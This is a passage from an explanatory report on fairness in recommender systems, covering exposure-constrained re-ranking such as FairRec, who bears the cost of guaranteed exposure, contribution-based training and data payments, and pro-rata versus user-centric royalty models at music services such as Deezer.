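| LightGCN, Gowalla | 0.1805 | 0.1766 | 0.1804 | 0.1797 | 0.5, 0 |
| LightGCN, Yelp | 0.0620 | 0.0629 | 0.0630 | 0.0641 | 1, 0.25 |
| LightGCN, Amazon | 0.0349 | 0.0351 | 0.0351 | 0.0352 | 0.25, 0.25 |

With matrix factorization, PAIR raised recall by 20.1% on average and niche users' recall by 23.0%. Most of these gains came from the item weights alone. On Gowalla, tuning set α to 0, which made PAIR identical to item weighting, and on Yelp item weighting alone did slightly better than PAIR. On Amazon, tuning switched the item weights off and the gain came from the activity weight, but plain BPR with α = 1 still scored slightly higher than PAIR.

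With LightGCN, recall rose by only 1.2% on average and fell slightly on Gowalla. The activity weight helped most on Yelp, where PAIR's recall was 1.7% higher than with item weights alone. On Yelp and Amazon, the activity weight also weakened the correlation between an item's popularity and how highly the model ranked it for people who had chosen it. The correlation was 0.38 on both datasets with PAIR, 0.40 with item weights alone, and 0.41 to 0.42 with neither.

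These gains are small compared with those from choosing a better model. On Gowalla, switching from unweighted matrix factorization to unweighted LightGCN raises recall by 85%. PAIR favours active users only relative to LightGCN's usual training, which gives all users equal weight. In five of the six cases, its α was below 1, so it gave active users less weight than plain BPR does.

Mainstream users' recall appears to have improved along with niche users'. Liu, Weis and colleagues don't report it separately, but it can be estimated from the figures for niche users and for all users, because about half of all users are niche. With matrix factorization on Yelp, niche users' recall rose from 0.027 to 0.035 and mainstream users' from about 0.028 to 0.034. On Gowalla, niche users' recall rose from 0.120 to 0.140 and mainstream users' from about 0.075 to 0.100, though niche users there were better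 served to begin with, contrary to the usual pattern. Better training can therefore help both groups, because the original model failed to use some of the information about each.

Providers benefited much less from PAIR. With LightGCN on Yelp, it increased the share of businesses that appeared in at least one user's top 20 from 39.8% to 40.9%, so about 59% still didn't appear in any user's top 20.

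### Re-ranking under an exposure constraint

A simple way to re-rank is to add a bonus to the scores of less popular items. Liu, Weis and colleagues tested such a bonus for comparison. With matrix factorization on Amazon, it raised the share of books that appeared in at least one user's top 20 from 46% to 92%, but cut recall by about half. With the far more accurate LightGCN, the share rose from 24% to 30% and recall didn't fall. They tuned the bonus separately for each model, so these figures don't isolate the effect of accuracy, but a re-ranker that relies on inaccurate scores can easily promote the wrong niche items.

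A bonus also promises nothing to any particular provider. Exposure-constrained re-ranking turns the promise into a condition that the lists must meet. Let rᵢⱼ be the model's estimate of how relevant item j is to user i, and let wᵢⱼ be 1 if the item is in that user's list and 0 if not. One version, which Seputis and colleagues use, chooses the lists for m users to maximize:

(1/m) Σᵢ [Σⱼ wᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ / (highest r for user i)]

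subject to two conditions:

- Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = k for every user, so that everyone gets k items.
- Σᵢ wᵢⱼ ≥ s · E for every item, where E is the highest minimum that the platform could guarantee to all items at once.

The platform sets the strictness s between 0 and 1, where 0 guarantees nothing. Another version replaces the average in the first formula with the result for the worst-served user.

In the smallest interesting case, two users have one slot each and there are two items:

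| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| User 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The platform can fill the slots in several ways. For simplicity, the totals below add up the values without dividing by each user's best:

| | User 1 gets | User 2 gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best picks | A (0.9) | A (0.8) | 1.7 |
| User 2 sees B | A (0.9) | B (0.7) | 1.6 |
| User 1 sees B | B (0.6) | A (0.8) | 1.4 |
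| Taking turns | 0.75 on average | 0.75 on average | 1.5 |

With the best picks, B gets no exposure. Showing B once causes a loss of at least 0.1, and the loss is smallest when B is shown to user 2. If the platform solves the same problem every day, user 2 takes that loss every day.

Real platforms have too many combinations to list, and finding the exact optimum quickly becomes impractical. In tests with 500 users and 500 items, Seputis and colleagues instead allowed fractional values of wᵢⱼ and then gave each user the k items with the largest values. This matched the exact solution's average utility. Some faster methods violated the constraints, for example by leaving up to 7% of providers below their minimum.

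### How FairRec fills the lists

FairRec, the method of Patro and colleagues, takes a quicker route. Instead of searching for an optimum, it lets users pick in turn from a limited stock. For m users, n items and lists of length k:

1. Create ⌊mk/n⌋ copies of every item, the highest minimum that the slots allow. A platform that wants a lower minimum makes fewer copies.
2. Put the users in any order. Each in turn gets the item with the highest score for them, out of those that still have copies left and aren't already in their list.
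3. Repeat until the copies run out or a user has nothing left to choose from.
4. Fill any empty slots with each user's favourite remaining items, ignoring the limit on copies.

Every item reaches at least one user, and at least n − k items get the full minimum. The picking stops early only if some user has nothing left to choose, which means every item outside that user's list has used up its copies. That list has at most k items, so at least n − k items have reached the minimum.

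The Google Local data cover 11,172 users and 855 businesses in and around Manhattan. If each user gets a list of 20 recommendations, every business could be recommended at least 261 times, and at least 835 businesses are guaranteed to reach that minimum. A formula in *Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms* implies that halving the minimum would guarantee it for at least 98.8% of the businesses.

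FairRec also limits envy among users. One user may prefer another's list, but only if removing a single item from that list would end the preference. Suppose Ana picks before Ben in every round. She never envies him, because she could have taken whatever he took. Ben picks before Ana's next turn, so he likes each of his items at least as much as the one she takes in the following round. He can therefore envy her only because of her first pick.

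This guarantee is weak for short lists, and lists of one always satisfy it. In the two-user example, FairRec makes one copy of each item. If user 1 picks first, user 2 gets B and the total is 1.6. If user 2 picks first, user 1 gets B and the total is 1.4. Both outcomes pass the test, because removing the only item from a list leaves nothing to envy. The order of picking decides who loses out, and FairRec doesn't specify that order. Drawing the order at random each time would amount to taking turns.

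In simulations, Patro and colleagues found that FairRec's lists were nearly as relevant to users as unconstrained lists. Popular providers lost exposure. Averaged across all providers, with gains counted as zero, the loss was up to 20% of earlier exposure. Recommending whatever had the least exposure so far also evened out exposure, but it made users' lists much less relevant, and some users lost far more relevance than others.

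FairRec treats every slot as equally valuable, so a platform could put all the guaranteed items at the bottom of its lists and still meet the minimum, even though NDCG's weights imply that position 20 gets less than a quarter of the attention that position 1 does. FairRec also computes all users' lists at once, which suits a weekly email better than a home page that must be generated whenever someone opens the app.

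### When a minimum costs users little

Users lose least from guaranteed item exposure when their tastes differ. If half of the users value A at 0.9 and B at 0.1, and the other half have the opposite tastes, recommending each user's favorite already gives each item half of the audience. If everyone instead has the first group's tastes, each user who is recommended B loses 0.8. In *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024) prove a general version of this for two types of user with opposite preferences and one recommendation each. The worst-served user's loss is smallest when the types are equally common and grows as one type becomes more common than the other.

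Greenwood and colleagues then built a recommender for the preprint site arXiv, estimating researchers' interest in new computer science papers from the text of papers they had written before. Without constraints, more than 47% of new papers had almost no chance of reaching anyone. When papers were guaranteed up to about 90% of the maximum possible minimum benefit, the worst-served reader lost fairly little, but beyond that the loss rose steeply. The loss was also larger among readers with similar interests. The researchers therefore advise platforms to set a minimum across the whole population, not separately within each group of similar users. Their measure of benefit is rough, since similar wording only weakly predicted which papers people went on to cite.

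A minimum reduces users' utility more when recommendation lists are longer. Seputis and colleagues found that users lost almost no utility when each received one recommendation, but lost 15–25% when each received ten under the highest minimum. They used 943 MovieLens users and 1,680 films, 10,000 Amazon users and 10,000 products, and a simulated market with 1,000 users and 1,000 items. They suggest that the loss grows because each user has more slots to fill beyond their best match, and many users want the same items.

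If each of the 943 users in the full MovieLens data gets one recommendation, some of the 1,680 films must get none. The highest possible minimum per film is therefore zero, and guaranteeing it requires no change to the recommendations. With 10,000 users, 10,000 products and ten recommendations per user, the highest minimum is ten per product, which uses every slot. The 15–25% loss is therefore close to the loss from exactly equal exposure, and a moderate minimum causes a smaller loss.

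It's less clear why Patro and colleagues found so little loss even at the highest minimum. Both studies measured users' benefit by the model's own scores. If a model gives hundreds of items nearly the same score for a user, exchanging one for another barely changes the measured benefit, whether or not the user would mind.

Seputis and colleagues also looked at how the loss of relevance is spread among groups of users, such as fans of different film genres. When they maximized average utility or protected the worst-served individual, disadvantaged groups' recommendations were 20–40% less relevant than those of advantaged groups. They then minimized the average loss among the worst-served groups, a measure from finance called conditional value at risk. In some tests they set it to cover the worst 5% of 18 groups, which is less than one group, so the method protected only the worst-served group.

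Their finding that moderate minimums can be good for business depends on two assumptions. First, each simulated item sold out after one purchase, so showing everyone the same favourites wasted slots. That is realistic for second-hand clothes, such as those sold on Vinted, the lead author's employer, but not for songs or films. Second, they assigned higher prices to less popular items, so spreading exposure was bound to raise the value of sales to some extent. They acknowledge that this second result reflects the assumed prices and isn't direct evidence about revenue.

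Re-ranking can't raise utility as measured by the model's own scores, because the original lists already contain the highest-scoring items. But accuracy on interactions held out for testing can rise if the scores were wrong. Rahmani and colleagues re-ranked lists from four recommenders on eight datasets to narrow gaps between groups. Narrowing the gap in exposure between popular and less popular items reduced average accuracy from 0.2832 to 0.2756. Narrowing the gap between user groups at the same time raised it to 0.2868. These differences are small, and held-out interactions overrepresent popular items, so such a test probably exaggerates the loss in accuracy from showing niche ones.

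### Who should pay

In the two-user example, user 2 pays because they are more tolerant. Seeing B costs them 0.1, while it would cost user 1 0.3. The platform could divide the cost of showing B once per round in other ways:

| | User 1's average loss | User 2's average loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 0 | 0.10 | 1.60 |
| Equal losses | 0.075 | 0.075 | 1.55 |
| Taking turns | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.50 |

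If the users take turns seeing B, user 1 loses three times as much as user 2. To equalize the losses, the platform would show B to user 2 three times out of four. Minimizing the total loss instead has the advantage of wasting the least, and on a platform with many items the burden may shift between users, since someone who is flexible about one item may be particular about another. However, the same flexible people may end up bearing the losses repeatedly.

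Showing an item to whichever user loses least also gives users a reason to misrepresent their tastes. Farastu, Mattei and Burke (2022), in *Who Pays?*, point out that some re-rankers deliberately promote disadvantaged providers' items to users with varied tastes, so users can benefit from appearing to have narrow ones. Suppose user 2 avoids anything like B until the system estimates their interest in it at 0.4. Showing B to user 2 now appears to reduce the total by 0.4, so the system shows it to user 1 instead. User 2 avoids a loss of 0.1, user 1 loses 0.3, and the true total falls to 1.4. User 2 benefits as long as the false profile worsens their other recommendations by less than 0.1. If the platform didn't show B to user 1 instead, B's provider would lose the exposure.

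Farastu and colleagues make this argument without evidence that users do it. Most people probably don't know such a rule exists, and those who do would have to avoid things they like. Farastu and colleagues discuss two remedies. The platform can put a minimum number of the promoted items in everyone's list, though users may learn to ignore them. It can also cap how much any one user loses, which limits what a pretender can push onto others but doesn't stop the pretending. They count FairRec's limit on envy as a cap of this kind, although it has no effect on lists of one item.

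New users may bear the loss from a guarantee of exposure for items even if their tastes aren't flexible. Suppose half of the established users value three items at 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other half value them at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The platform knows nothing about a newcomer, so it assumes the average values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5. If the guarantee requires someone to see the middle item, the platform estimates that a newcomer would lose 0.3 and an established user 0.7, so it shows the item to the newcomer. But every newcomer belongs to one of the two types and likes the middle item no more than anyone else does. Newcomers therefore get 0.2 instead of the average of 0.5 they would have got from the first or third item without the guarantee.

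Greenwood and colleagues prove that in the worst case this effect can deprive a newcomer of nearly all the benefit of correct estimates, even if the platform is trying to protect its worst-served user. In their arXiv test, they hid the histories of 10% of readers and found no such effect on average. Recommendations for the worst-served of these readers were already so poor that guaranteeing a minimum for papers hardly made them worse. With other measures of fairness, the harm from missing histories appeared to rise, but only close to the strictest guarantees.

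None of these rules accounts for what users contribute. A person with a long and varied history may have supplied much of the data the model used to learn about obscure items. The same history makes that person look flexible, so a re-ranker that minimizes total loss may also send them more of the items nobody else wants. An auditor can check for this by comparing each user's loss from re-ranking with that user's outflow.

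## Linking service or payment to contribution

A platform can reward people for their data by giving them better recommendations or paying them. Better recommendations are hard to allocate because everyone shares one model, and a rule that favours some users can make recommendations worse for others. Money is easier to divide, but someone still has to decide what each person's data are worth.

### Training a model to favour contributors

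In *Aligning Performance with Contribution* (October 2026), Zhang and colleagues turn their fairness rule into a training method. They first train an ordinary recommender and take three measurements for each user from the early rounds:

- Volume is the user's number of interactions.
- Loss alignment is minus the average loss on those interactions, so users whom the model predicts well score higher.
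- Optimization intensity is the average size of the gradients that the interactions produce, which shows how strongly they push the model to change.

The contribution score is the mean of three measurements (volume, alignment and intensity), each expressed in standard deviations above or below the average user. A user who is 1.5 above average in volume, 0.6 below in alignment and 0.6 above in intensity has a score of (1.5 − 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.5.

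Alignment and intensity partly cancel because alignment favours users with low losses, who tend to have small gradients. The model predicts a probability p that a user will choose an item, and its loss on an item the user did choose is −ln p. If p is 0.9, the loss is 0.11 and the error that drives the gradient is 0.1. If p is 0.5, they are 0.69 and 0.5. Volume may therefore decide much of the final order. Where alignment does matter, some agreement between score and service is built in, because the users it favours probably get accurate recommendations already. None of the measurements tests whether a user's data improve anyone else's recommendations.

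Zhang and colleagues then divide users into groups at natural gaps in the scores, aiming for between 10 and 20 groups depending on the dataset. They train a second model to minimize:

L = L_rec + λ₁ L_UIF + λ₂ L_UGF

L_rec is the usual recommendation loss. L_UIF increases with the differences in loss between members of the same group. L_UGF penalizes a group that is served worse than the next group down. If the groups run from the largest contributors to the smallest and ℓⱼ is the average loss of group j, then:

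L_UGF = Σⱼ max(0, ℓⱼ − ℓⱼ₊₁)

Suppose the top, middle and bottom groups have average losses of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.45. The top group has a lower loss than the middle group, as the rule requires, but the middle group's loss is 0.05 higher than the bottom group's, so the penalty is 0.05.

Training can remove that penalty by lowering the middle group's loss to 0.45 or by raising the bottom group's loss to 0.50. Both changes reduce L_UGF equally, but only the first also reduces L_rec. If L_rec is an average over all interactions and the bottom group supplies 5% of them, that group's loss has a weight of 0.05 in L_rec. With λ₂ = 0.1, making its recommendations worse would then lower the total loss. Zhang and colleagues use an optimizer that adjusts the balance between the three losses during training, which may reduce this effect, but the formula does not rule it out.

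### A combined score for accuracy and order

To compare methods, Zhang and colleagues combine accuracy and fairness in one number:

Q = average NDCG × UGF / (1 + UIF)

UIF is based on the squared differences in NDCG between members of the same group. UGF measures whether groups that contribute more get more accurate recommendations. It equals (ρ + 1) / 2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the groups' contributions and the accuracy of their recommendations, so it ranges from 0 when the two rankings are exactly reversed to 1 when they match.

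UGF matches neither the written rule, which allows equal service, nor L_UGF, which is zero when all groups have the same loss. Its rank correlation is undefined when all the accuracies are equal, and if a program counts that as zero, UGF is 0.5. Three groups with accuracies of 0.300, 0.301 and 0.302, in order of contribution, have a UGF of 1, so a difference that nobody would notice doubles Q. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 also have a UGF of 1, because ranks don't reflect the size of the gaps.

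Zhang and colleagues tested the method on MovieLens 100K, MovieLens 1M and Amazon reviews of office products, with three neural recommenders (NCF, DCN and DeepFM). For each user, they hid one item and checked how highly the model ranked it among 99 items the user had not chosen. This is much easier than finding it in a whole catalogue, so the scores look higher than those in most of the other studies.

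On MovieLens 100K with NCF, Q rose from 0.142 to 0.156 over five runs. NDCG fell by 5%, from 0.363 to 0.346, and UIF hardly changed, so the gain in Q came entirely from UGF, which rose from 0.49 to 0.56. If the spreads in the results are standard deviations, the standard error of the difference in Q is about 0.019, larger than the gain of 0.014.

The method raised Q above the ordinary model's level in all nine combinations of dataset and recommender. That consistency is some evidence of a real effect, although only one of the nine gains exceeds two standard errors. Average NDCG fell in all nine, so some users must have lost accuracy, but the results don't show which groups they belonged to.

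### Summary claims and detailed results

Zhang and colleagues also compared their method with three earlier ones. AFRL removes information about sensitive attributes such as gender from user embeddings. FairNS varies how many unchosen items the model trains on for each group, and CUGF gives users different weights and lists of different lengths. Their summary of the results doesn't always agree with their tables:

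| Claim in the summary | Results in the tables |
|---|---|
| Higher Q than AFRL in 8 of 9 cases | Higher in all 9 |
| Over 90% of the ordinary model's accuracy kept | True in 8 of 9 cases; 85% with DCN on MovieLens 1M |
| AFRL falls to about 40% of ordinary accuracy | Between 31% and 96% |
| Accuracy within 3% of FairNS | 7.5% lower in one case and 55% lower in another |
| Higher Q than CUGF in every case | True |

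The most serious discrepancy is the 55% gap in NDCG on the office products with NCF, where FairNS scored 0.231 and the new method 0.104. The hidden item reached the top ten for 39% of users with FairNS and 19% with the new method, compared with 10% for a random order. The new method still had the higher Q (0.078 against 0.073) because its UGF was 0.85, against 0.40 for FairNS.

Zhang and colleagues multiplied the parts of Q so that strength in one could not fully make up for weakness in another. In this case, however, strength in one part more than offset weakness in another. A platform that selected its model by Q would have put the groups in the right order but halved the average accuracy of its recommendations.

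They also used Q to choose the settings for every method. That treats the methods alike, but the earlier ones were not designed to order users by contribution, so their lower scores mostly reflect their different goals.

### Two correlations that seem to conflict

In the ordinary models, larger contributors did not reliably get more accurate recommendations. Converting UGF back into a rank correlation gives values from −0.31 to 0.47 across the nine combinations, five of them negative. Sundararajan and Krichene, using one of the same datasets, found a correlation of 0.97 between what users contributed and what they received.

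Both results can be true because one compares totals and the other compares averages. Suppose Ana has 200 ratings and Ben has 50, and a researcher hides a fifth of each person's ratings. If other people's data reduce the loss on every hidden rating by 0.1, Ana's inflow is 40 × 0.1 = 4 and Ben's is 10 × 0.1 = 1. If each training rating brings other users a benefit of 0.025, Ana's outflow is 160 × 0.025 = 4 and Ben's is 40 × 0.025 = 1. Each person's inflow equals their outflow, yet Ana's predictions improve no more per rating than Ben's.

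Zhang and colleagues hide one item per user, so a long history can't raise a user's accuracy score just by adding more predictions to improve. Their accuracy scores also include the benefit of a user's own history, which inflow excludes, and their contribution score doesn't measure outflow. An auditor could find out how much of the 0.97 correlation is due to activity by dividing each user's inflow by their number of hidden ratings and outflow by their number of training ratings, then recalculating the correlation.

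Heavy users can benefit more in total because they use the service more, even if their individual recommendations are no better. That would satisfy reciprocity but could still break the contribution rule.

### Does rewarding contribution leave users better off?

Zhang and colleagues prove that proportional shares bring in more data and raise total quality, but this doesn't show that users end up better off, because contributing can take effort or reduce their privacy.

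Suppose four identical users each choose how much data, c, to contribute. Total quality is the square root of their total data, and each user loses c²/2 by contributing. Each user adds data until the loss from adding a little more equals the benefit to them. Adding data increases a user's loss at the rate c. When everyone contributes c, the total is 4c, and adding data raises total quality at the rate 1/(2√(4c)).

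With equal shares, a user gets a quarter of that increase:

¼ × 1/(2√(4c)) = c, so c = 0.16

With proportional shares, extra data also bring the user a larger part of the existing total:

¾ × √(4c)/(4c) + ¼ × 1/(2√(4c)) = c, so c = 0.58

If the four users could agree on a level together, they would count the whole increase in quality:

1/(2√(4c)) = c, so c = 0.40

| | Data per user | Total quality | Quality per user | Cost per user | Net payoff |
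|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.198 | 0.012 | 0.186 |
| Proportional shares | 0.58 | 1.52 | 0.380 | 0.166 | 0.214 |
| Joint optimum | 0.40 | 1.26 | 0.315 | 0.079 | 0.236 |

With equal shares, the four users supply too little data, because three-quarters of the benefit of each contribution goes to the others. With proportional shares, they supply too much, because part of what each user gains by contributing is taken from the other three. The problem resembles overfishing, where each boat's catch leaves less for the rest. Proportional shares produce the highest total quality, but the users would be better off supplying less data and accepting somewhat worse recommendations.

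Proportional shares still give a higher net payoff than equal ones in this example, but that depends on how much extra data improve the model. If total quality were the tenth root of total data instead of the square root, the net payoff would be 0.219 with equal shares and 0.163 with proportional ones. The proof's assumptions would still hold, and proportional shares would still lead to more data and higher quality, but users would be worse off because they would be competing for shares of a total that hardly grows. A large platform with plenty of data on most items may be closer to this case, though it may not be for niche items.

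The training method also gives users a weaker incentive than the model does, because it only requires that groups that contribute more are served at least as well as groups that contribute less. The rule is satisfied even if all groups are served equally, and a user who contributes a little more but stays in the same group should get the same service as before. The rule also couldn't affect what users do unless they knew it existed and had some idea of their score.

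### Newcomers, privacy and access

One objection to Zhang and colleagues' rule is that it penalizes newcomers, people with limited access and people who protect their privacy. Zhang and colleagues respond by proposing a minimum quality of service, which would address the worst form of the objection, where the platform neglects small contributors altogether. But neither Q nor any of the method's three losses sets a minimum, and they don't suggest what it should be. They also excluded users with fewer than ten interactions, so their experiments provide little evidence about newcomers.

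One option is to guarantee each group at least the accuracy it gets from the ordinary model. The platform could then improve service for large contributors but not worsen it for anyone else. This guarantee would be strict, since average accuracy fell in every test, and it might leave little room to change how the groups rank in accuracy.

If the guaranteed minimum quality were lower, people who keep their data private would lose any quality above that minimum. Some loss is unavoidable, because a recommender can't match films to a person's tastes without data about them. Training the model to increase that loss is harder to justify, since people who deleted their history would lose more than the missing data require.

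Contribution can also be a proxy for legally protected characteristics. On Last.fm, Neophytou and colleagues found fewer women than men in the highest band of usage and more older listeners than young ones in the lowest. A rule that ranks users partly by volume would tend to place women and older listeners lower. Zhang and colleagues want their rule to complement protections for such groups, but the two can require opposite changes, and a platform would have to decide which takes priority.

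### Exchanging data without payment

When organizations exchange data, they can withhold some of it from a partner that gives little in return. The exchanges that Akrami and colleagues analyze, in which a central server decides how much of each dataset goes to whom, suit bodies such as hospitals and universities that may not be allowed to sell data for profit. If uⱼ is the benefit that participant j gets from all the data it receives, and ψᵢⱼ is the part of that benefit credited to participant i, the exchange is reciprocal when, for every i:

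uᵢ ≥ Σⱼ ψᵢⱼ

Participants don't have to repay the same partner who helped them. Hospital A can help B, B can help C, and C can help A. The Shapley value or another rule can assign the credits, provided that the credits for each participant's benefit add up to that benefit. Total credits then equal total benefits, so if anyone received more than they contributed, someone else would have to receive less than they contributed. The condition can therefore hold only if everyone receives exactly as much as they contribute.

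The exchange must also be core-stable, which means that no group of participants could arrange an exchange among themselves that every one of them would strictly prefer. An invented example shows what reciprocity can cost. All of hospital A's data would be worth 6 to hospital B, and all of B's would be worth 2 to A, with benefits proportional to the fraction shared:

| | Share of A's data sent to B | Share of B's data sent to A | A's benefit | B's benefit |
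|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | 100% | 100% | 2 | 6 |
| Reciprocal exchange | 33% | 100% | 2 | 2 |

The reciprocal exchange is core-stable, because A already gets everything that B can give and no other arrangement would make both strictly better off. But A gains nothing by withholding two-thirds of its data, and B loses 4. Unlike with ordinary goods, A can share a copy of its data at almost no cost and still keep the original, so withholding data does little for A unless sharing carries a risk to privacy or helps a competitor.

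The argument for accepting such a loss is that organizations may otherwise share nothing. Akrami and colleagues cite research in public health and science that identifies a lack of reciprocity as a core barrier to data sharing. If hospital A would refuse full sharing as unfair, the reciprocal exchange raises the total benefit from 0 to 4.

Such an exchange is hard to find because one participant's contribution depends on what the others send. If two hospitals have similar patients, extra data from one reduce the credit due to the other. Akrami and colleagues give a procedure for finding an approximately reciprocal and stable exchange when credits behave in this way, as Shapley credits do when extra data bring diminishing benefits. The server must also be able to estimate how useful any combination of datasets would be to each participant, which in practice means training and testing models.

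### Paying people for their data

A platform that pays for data can reward Ana without changing Ben's recommendations. Paraschiv and Laoutaris propose that an online service return a fixed part of its revenue, for instance 5% or 10%, to its users in proportion to the value of their data. The two users in their earlier example, with Shapley values of 12.5 and 15.5, would get about 45 and 55 from a fund of 100.

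Paraschiv and Laoutaris reject several simpler schemes. Equal payments would ignore differences in what people supply, and a fixed price per unit of data would ignore the fact that its value depends on its use. They also reject compensation for lost privacy, because it would treat users as victims rather than as partners in producing the service.

Payments from a single service would probably be small. If subscribers pay 10 a month and the service returns 5%, the average payment is 0.50. With some users worth up to four times as much as others, payments might range from about 0.20 to 0.80. One much larger estimate is that a family of four could one day earn up to $20,000 a year from its data, but it assumes a far more automated economy and is not limited to recommenders.

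Who gets the money would depend on how data is valued. Paraschiv and Laoutaris tested a second method alongside the one based on Shapley values. For each user, it counts the films that the user has rated but people with similar tastes have not. It needs only one round of training, but it always gave some users a value of zero. Like the first method, it gave higher values to people who rated mainly popular films. A platform that adopted Liu, Weis and colleagues' measure would instead pay active niche users the most.

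Payments give users a reason to manipulate the measure of their contribution. Paraschiv and Laoutaris warn that users could earn more by rating popular films highly and unpopular ones poorly, whatever they think of them. The platform would then pay for ratings that add no new information, and the false ratings would make its recommendations worse. Newcomers would earn little under either method, though low pay may harm them less than poor recommendations would, since they joined for the recommendations.

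A platform could hardly charge people whose data make other users' recommendations worse, so it would need to set their payments to zero or higher. If the payment fund is fixed, raising their payments this way leaves less for everyone else.

Paraschiv and Laoutaris argue that payments need not reduce profits, because better data could improve the service and so raise revenue, but they don't test this. They also want users to be able to check how the platform calculated their payments, which is difficult when the value of each person's data depends on everyone else's.

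### Two ways of dividing subscription fees

Music services already divide money according to what people play, though they pay the owners of the music, not the listeners who supply the data. Suppose two subscribers pay 10 each. One plays artist X 90 times in a month, and the other plays artist Y 10 times. Leaving aside the platform's cut, the usual rules give:

| | Artist X | Artist Y |
|---|---|---|
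| Shared pool | 18 | 2 |
| Per-user division | 10 | 10 |

A shared pool, also called pro-rata or market-centric payment, divides all subscribers' fees by each artist's share of total plays. Per-user division, also called user-centric payment, divides each subscriber's fee only among the artists that subscriber played. Suppose two subscribers each pay 10, and one plays only artist X, 90 times, while the other plays only artist Y, 10 times. Under the shared pool, X gets 18 and Y gets 2, so 8 of the 10 paid by Y's fan goes to X, whom that fan never played. Under per-user division, each artist gets 10.

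Artists with heavy listeners earn more from a shared pool than they would if each user's payment were divided among the artists that user plays, according to a result cited in *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms* (2023). That paper finds "powerful arguments" for per-user division and suggests that the shared pool made sense before services could divide revenue this way. Supporters of the pool can answer that an artist played 90 times has provided more listening than one played 10 times. *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (2026) cites 2022 research showing that both artists and the platform can prefer the pool even though some users subsidize others.

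Pooled payment is more exposed to one kind of fraud than per-user division. Suppose a fraudster opens a third account for 10 and plays their own track 1,000 times, and the service pays out 70% of its revenue. The pool is then 21, and the track has 1,000 of the 1,100 plays, so the fraudster earns about 19 after spending 10. Under per-user division, the track can earn at most 7, so the fraudster loses money.

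*On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* argues that this weakness can be overcome. It discusses rules that mix the two methods, as well as Spotify's threshold for sharing in the revenue. Per-user division has its own weakness, because if a subscriber plays nothing all month, a single fake play from that account collects the entire payout from the fee. CNM's *Music streaming* (2021), a study by France's national music centre, warns that fraudsters could turn to inactive users or hack unused accounts on group subscriptions.

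The payment rule also changes how much a recommendation is worth. In the example with two subscribers, one extra play earns about 0.20 from the shared pool, whoever plays it. Under per-user division, a play of X by Y's fan earns 0.91 because that fan's fee covers 11 plays, while a play of Y by X's fan earns 0.11 because that fee covers 91. A recommender would therefore affect artists' earnings much more when it influences light listeners. CNM reports that some rights-holders are worried about such influence, but it did not measure how much money recommended plays earn.

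### What a change would do to artists' income

Earlier studies by interested parties contradicted each other. Deezer found that per-user division would help niche genres and lower-ranked artists. Spotify found that it would hurt independent labels and French artists. Merlin, which represents independent labels, found that it would mainly favour the major labels. CNM attributes much of this disagreement to differences in methods and data, few of which the parties disclosed.

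CNM's *Impact of online music streaming services adopting the UCPS* (user-centric payment system) applied a common method to Deezer and Spotify. The data covered Deezer's full 2019 sample and 100,000 randomly chosen Spotify users in France in the first half of 2019. Some other services declined to take part or lacked the resources to do so.

Per-user division moved money from rap and hip-hop to rock and pop, and from new releases to older music. Less popular artists gained in percentage terms, but outside the 10,000 most-played artists, the average difference was at most a few euros a year. Adami, a French society that collects royalties for performers, welcomed the study in *Rémunération des artistes / étude user centric* (2021) and concluded that the change would clearly not improve artists' pay.

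A later simulation by Moreau, Wikström and colleagues (2024), *Alternative payment models in the music streaming market*, also found that per-user division mainly moves money between genres and between stars and other artists. It used records of 890 million plays by 154,505 users, and the money moved mainly away from rap and hip-hop, superstars and new releases. The paper compared per-user division with an "artist-centric" model, which aims to pay professional artists more, and found that the artist-centric model did not significantly improve their pay.

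These studies recalculate payments for listening that has already happened, so they leave out any later changes in what platforms recommend, what labels promote or what artists record. The two platforms in CNM's study also gave very different estimates of the cost of switching.

### Current practice

Deezer (2023) announced an artist-centric model that also included stricter rules for suppliers and limits on noise tracks. Its catalogue had grown from 90 million to over 200 million pieces of content in two years. Deezer later capped the number of plays each user can account for within the shared pool at 1,000 a month, as Music Business Worldwide explains in *Deezer's artist centric model now has a new element dubbed user centric*. If someone plays 2,000 tracks in a month, each counts as half a play.

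The cap changes nothing for the two subscribers with 90 and 10 plays. If they instead played 9,000 and 1,000 tracks, each would count for 1,000 plays, and X and Y would get 10 each. The cap therefore matches per-user division when every subscriber reaches it and the ordinary pool when none does.

Deezer now wants to move to full per-user division by the end of 2027. Schlinger (2026) reports in *Deezer-CEO will bis Ende 2027 auf User Centric umstellen können* that Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, described the artist-centric model as an intermediate step. Lanternier said that changing everything at once would have had large financial effects and made it hard to get all the rights-holders to agree. He considers per-user division fairer overall and said Deezer has no financial reason to prefer it, since it pays out 70% of its revenue either way.

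Reports differ on how far Deezer has moved to per-user payment. Schlinger writes that about a third of its label partners have agreed to it, while Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer veut changer la façon dont les artistes sont payés*, reports that about a third of royalties are already paid this way. A third of the labels may not earn a third of the royalties, because a few labels own much of the most popular music. Smaller services can adopt per-user payment from the start. Vocana, which opened in November 2026 with 6.5 million artists, pays this way and offers a calculator for comparing its payouts with Spotify's (Houghton, 2026, *Indie Streamer Vocana Launches With Royalty Calculator*). Deezer, by contrast, needs the agreement of rights-holders it has been trying to persuade for nearly ten years, and Belfiore notes that the major labels have not confirmed its timetable.

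## Predicting what happens when users withhold or redirect their data

People who think they get too little for their data can withhold it, give it to a competitor, or alter the data the recommender receives. Simulating a withdrawal also shows how much other people depend on the data, because the simulation is a leave-one-out test with a whole group left out.

### Strikes and boycotts

In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated two kinds of protest. In a data strike, people delete their histories but keep using the service, as if they were logged out. In a boycott, they also stop using it. The researchers trained a form of matrix factorization on two MovieLens datasets, one with a million ratings by 6,040 people and the other with 20 million ratings by about 138,000. They then deleted the ratings of randomly chosen groups and retrained the model.

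Each model's score is its "surfaced hits", the share of its top picks that the user really gave four or more stars. If someone gave four or more stars to eight of their hidden films, the model picks its top eight from all the films hidden for that person. Boycotters score zero because they no longer receive recommendations. Strikers get films ranked by average rating.

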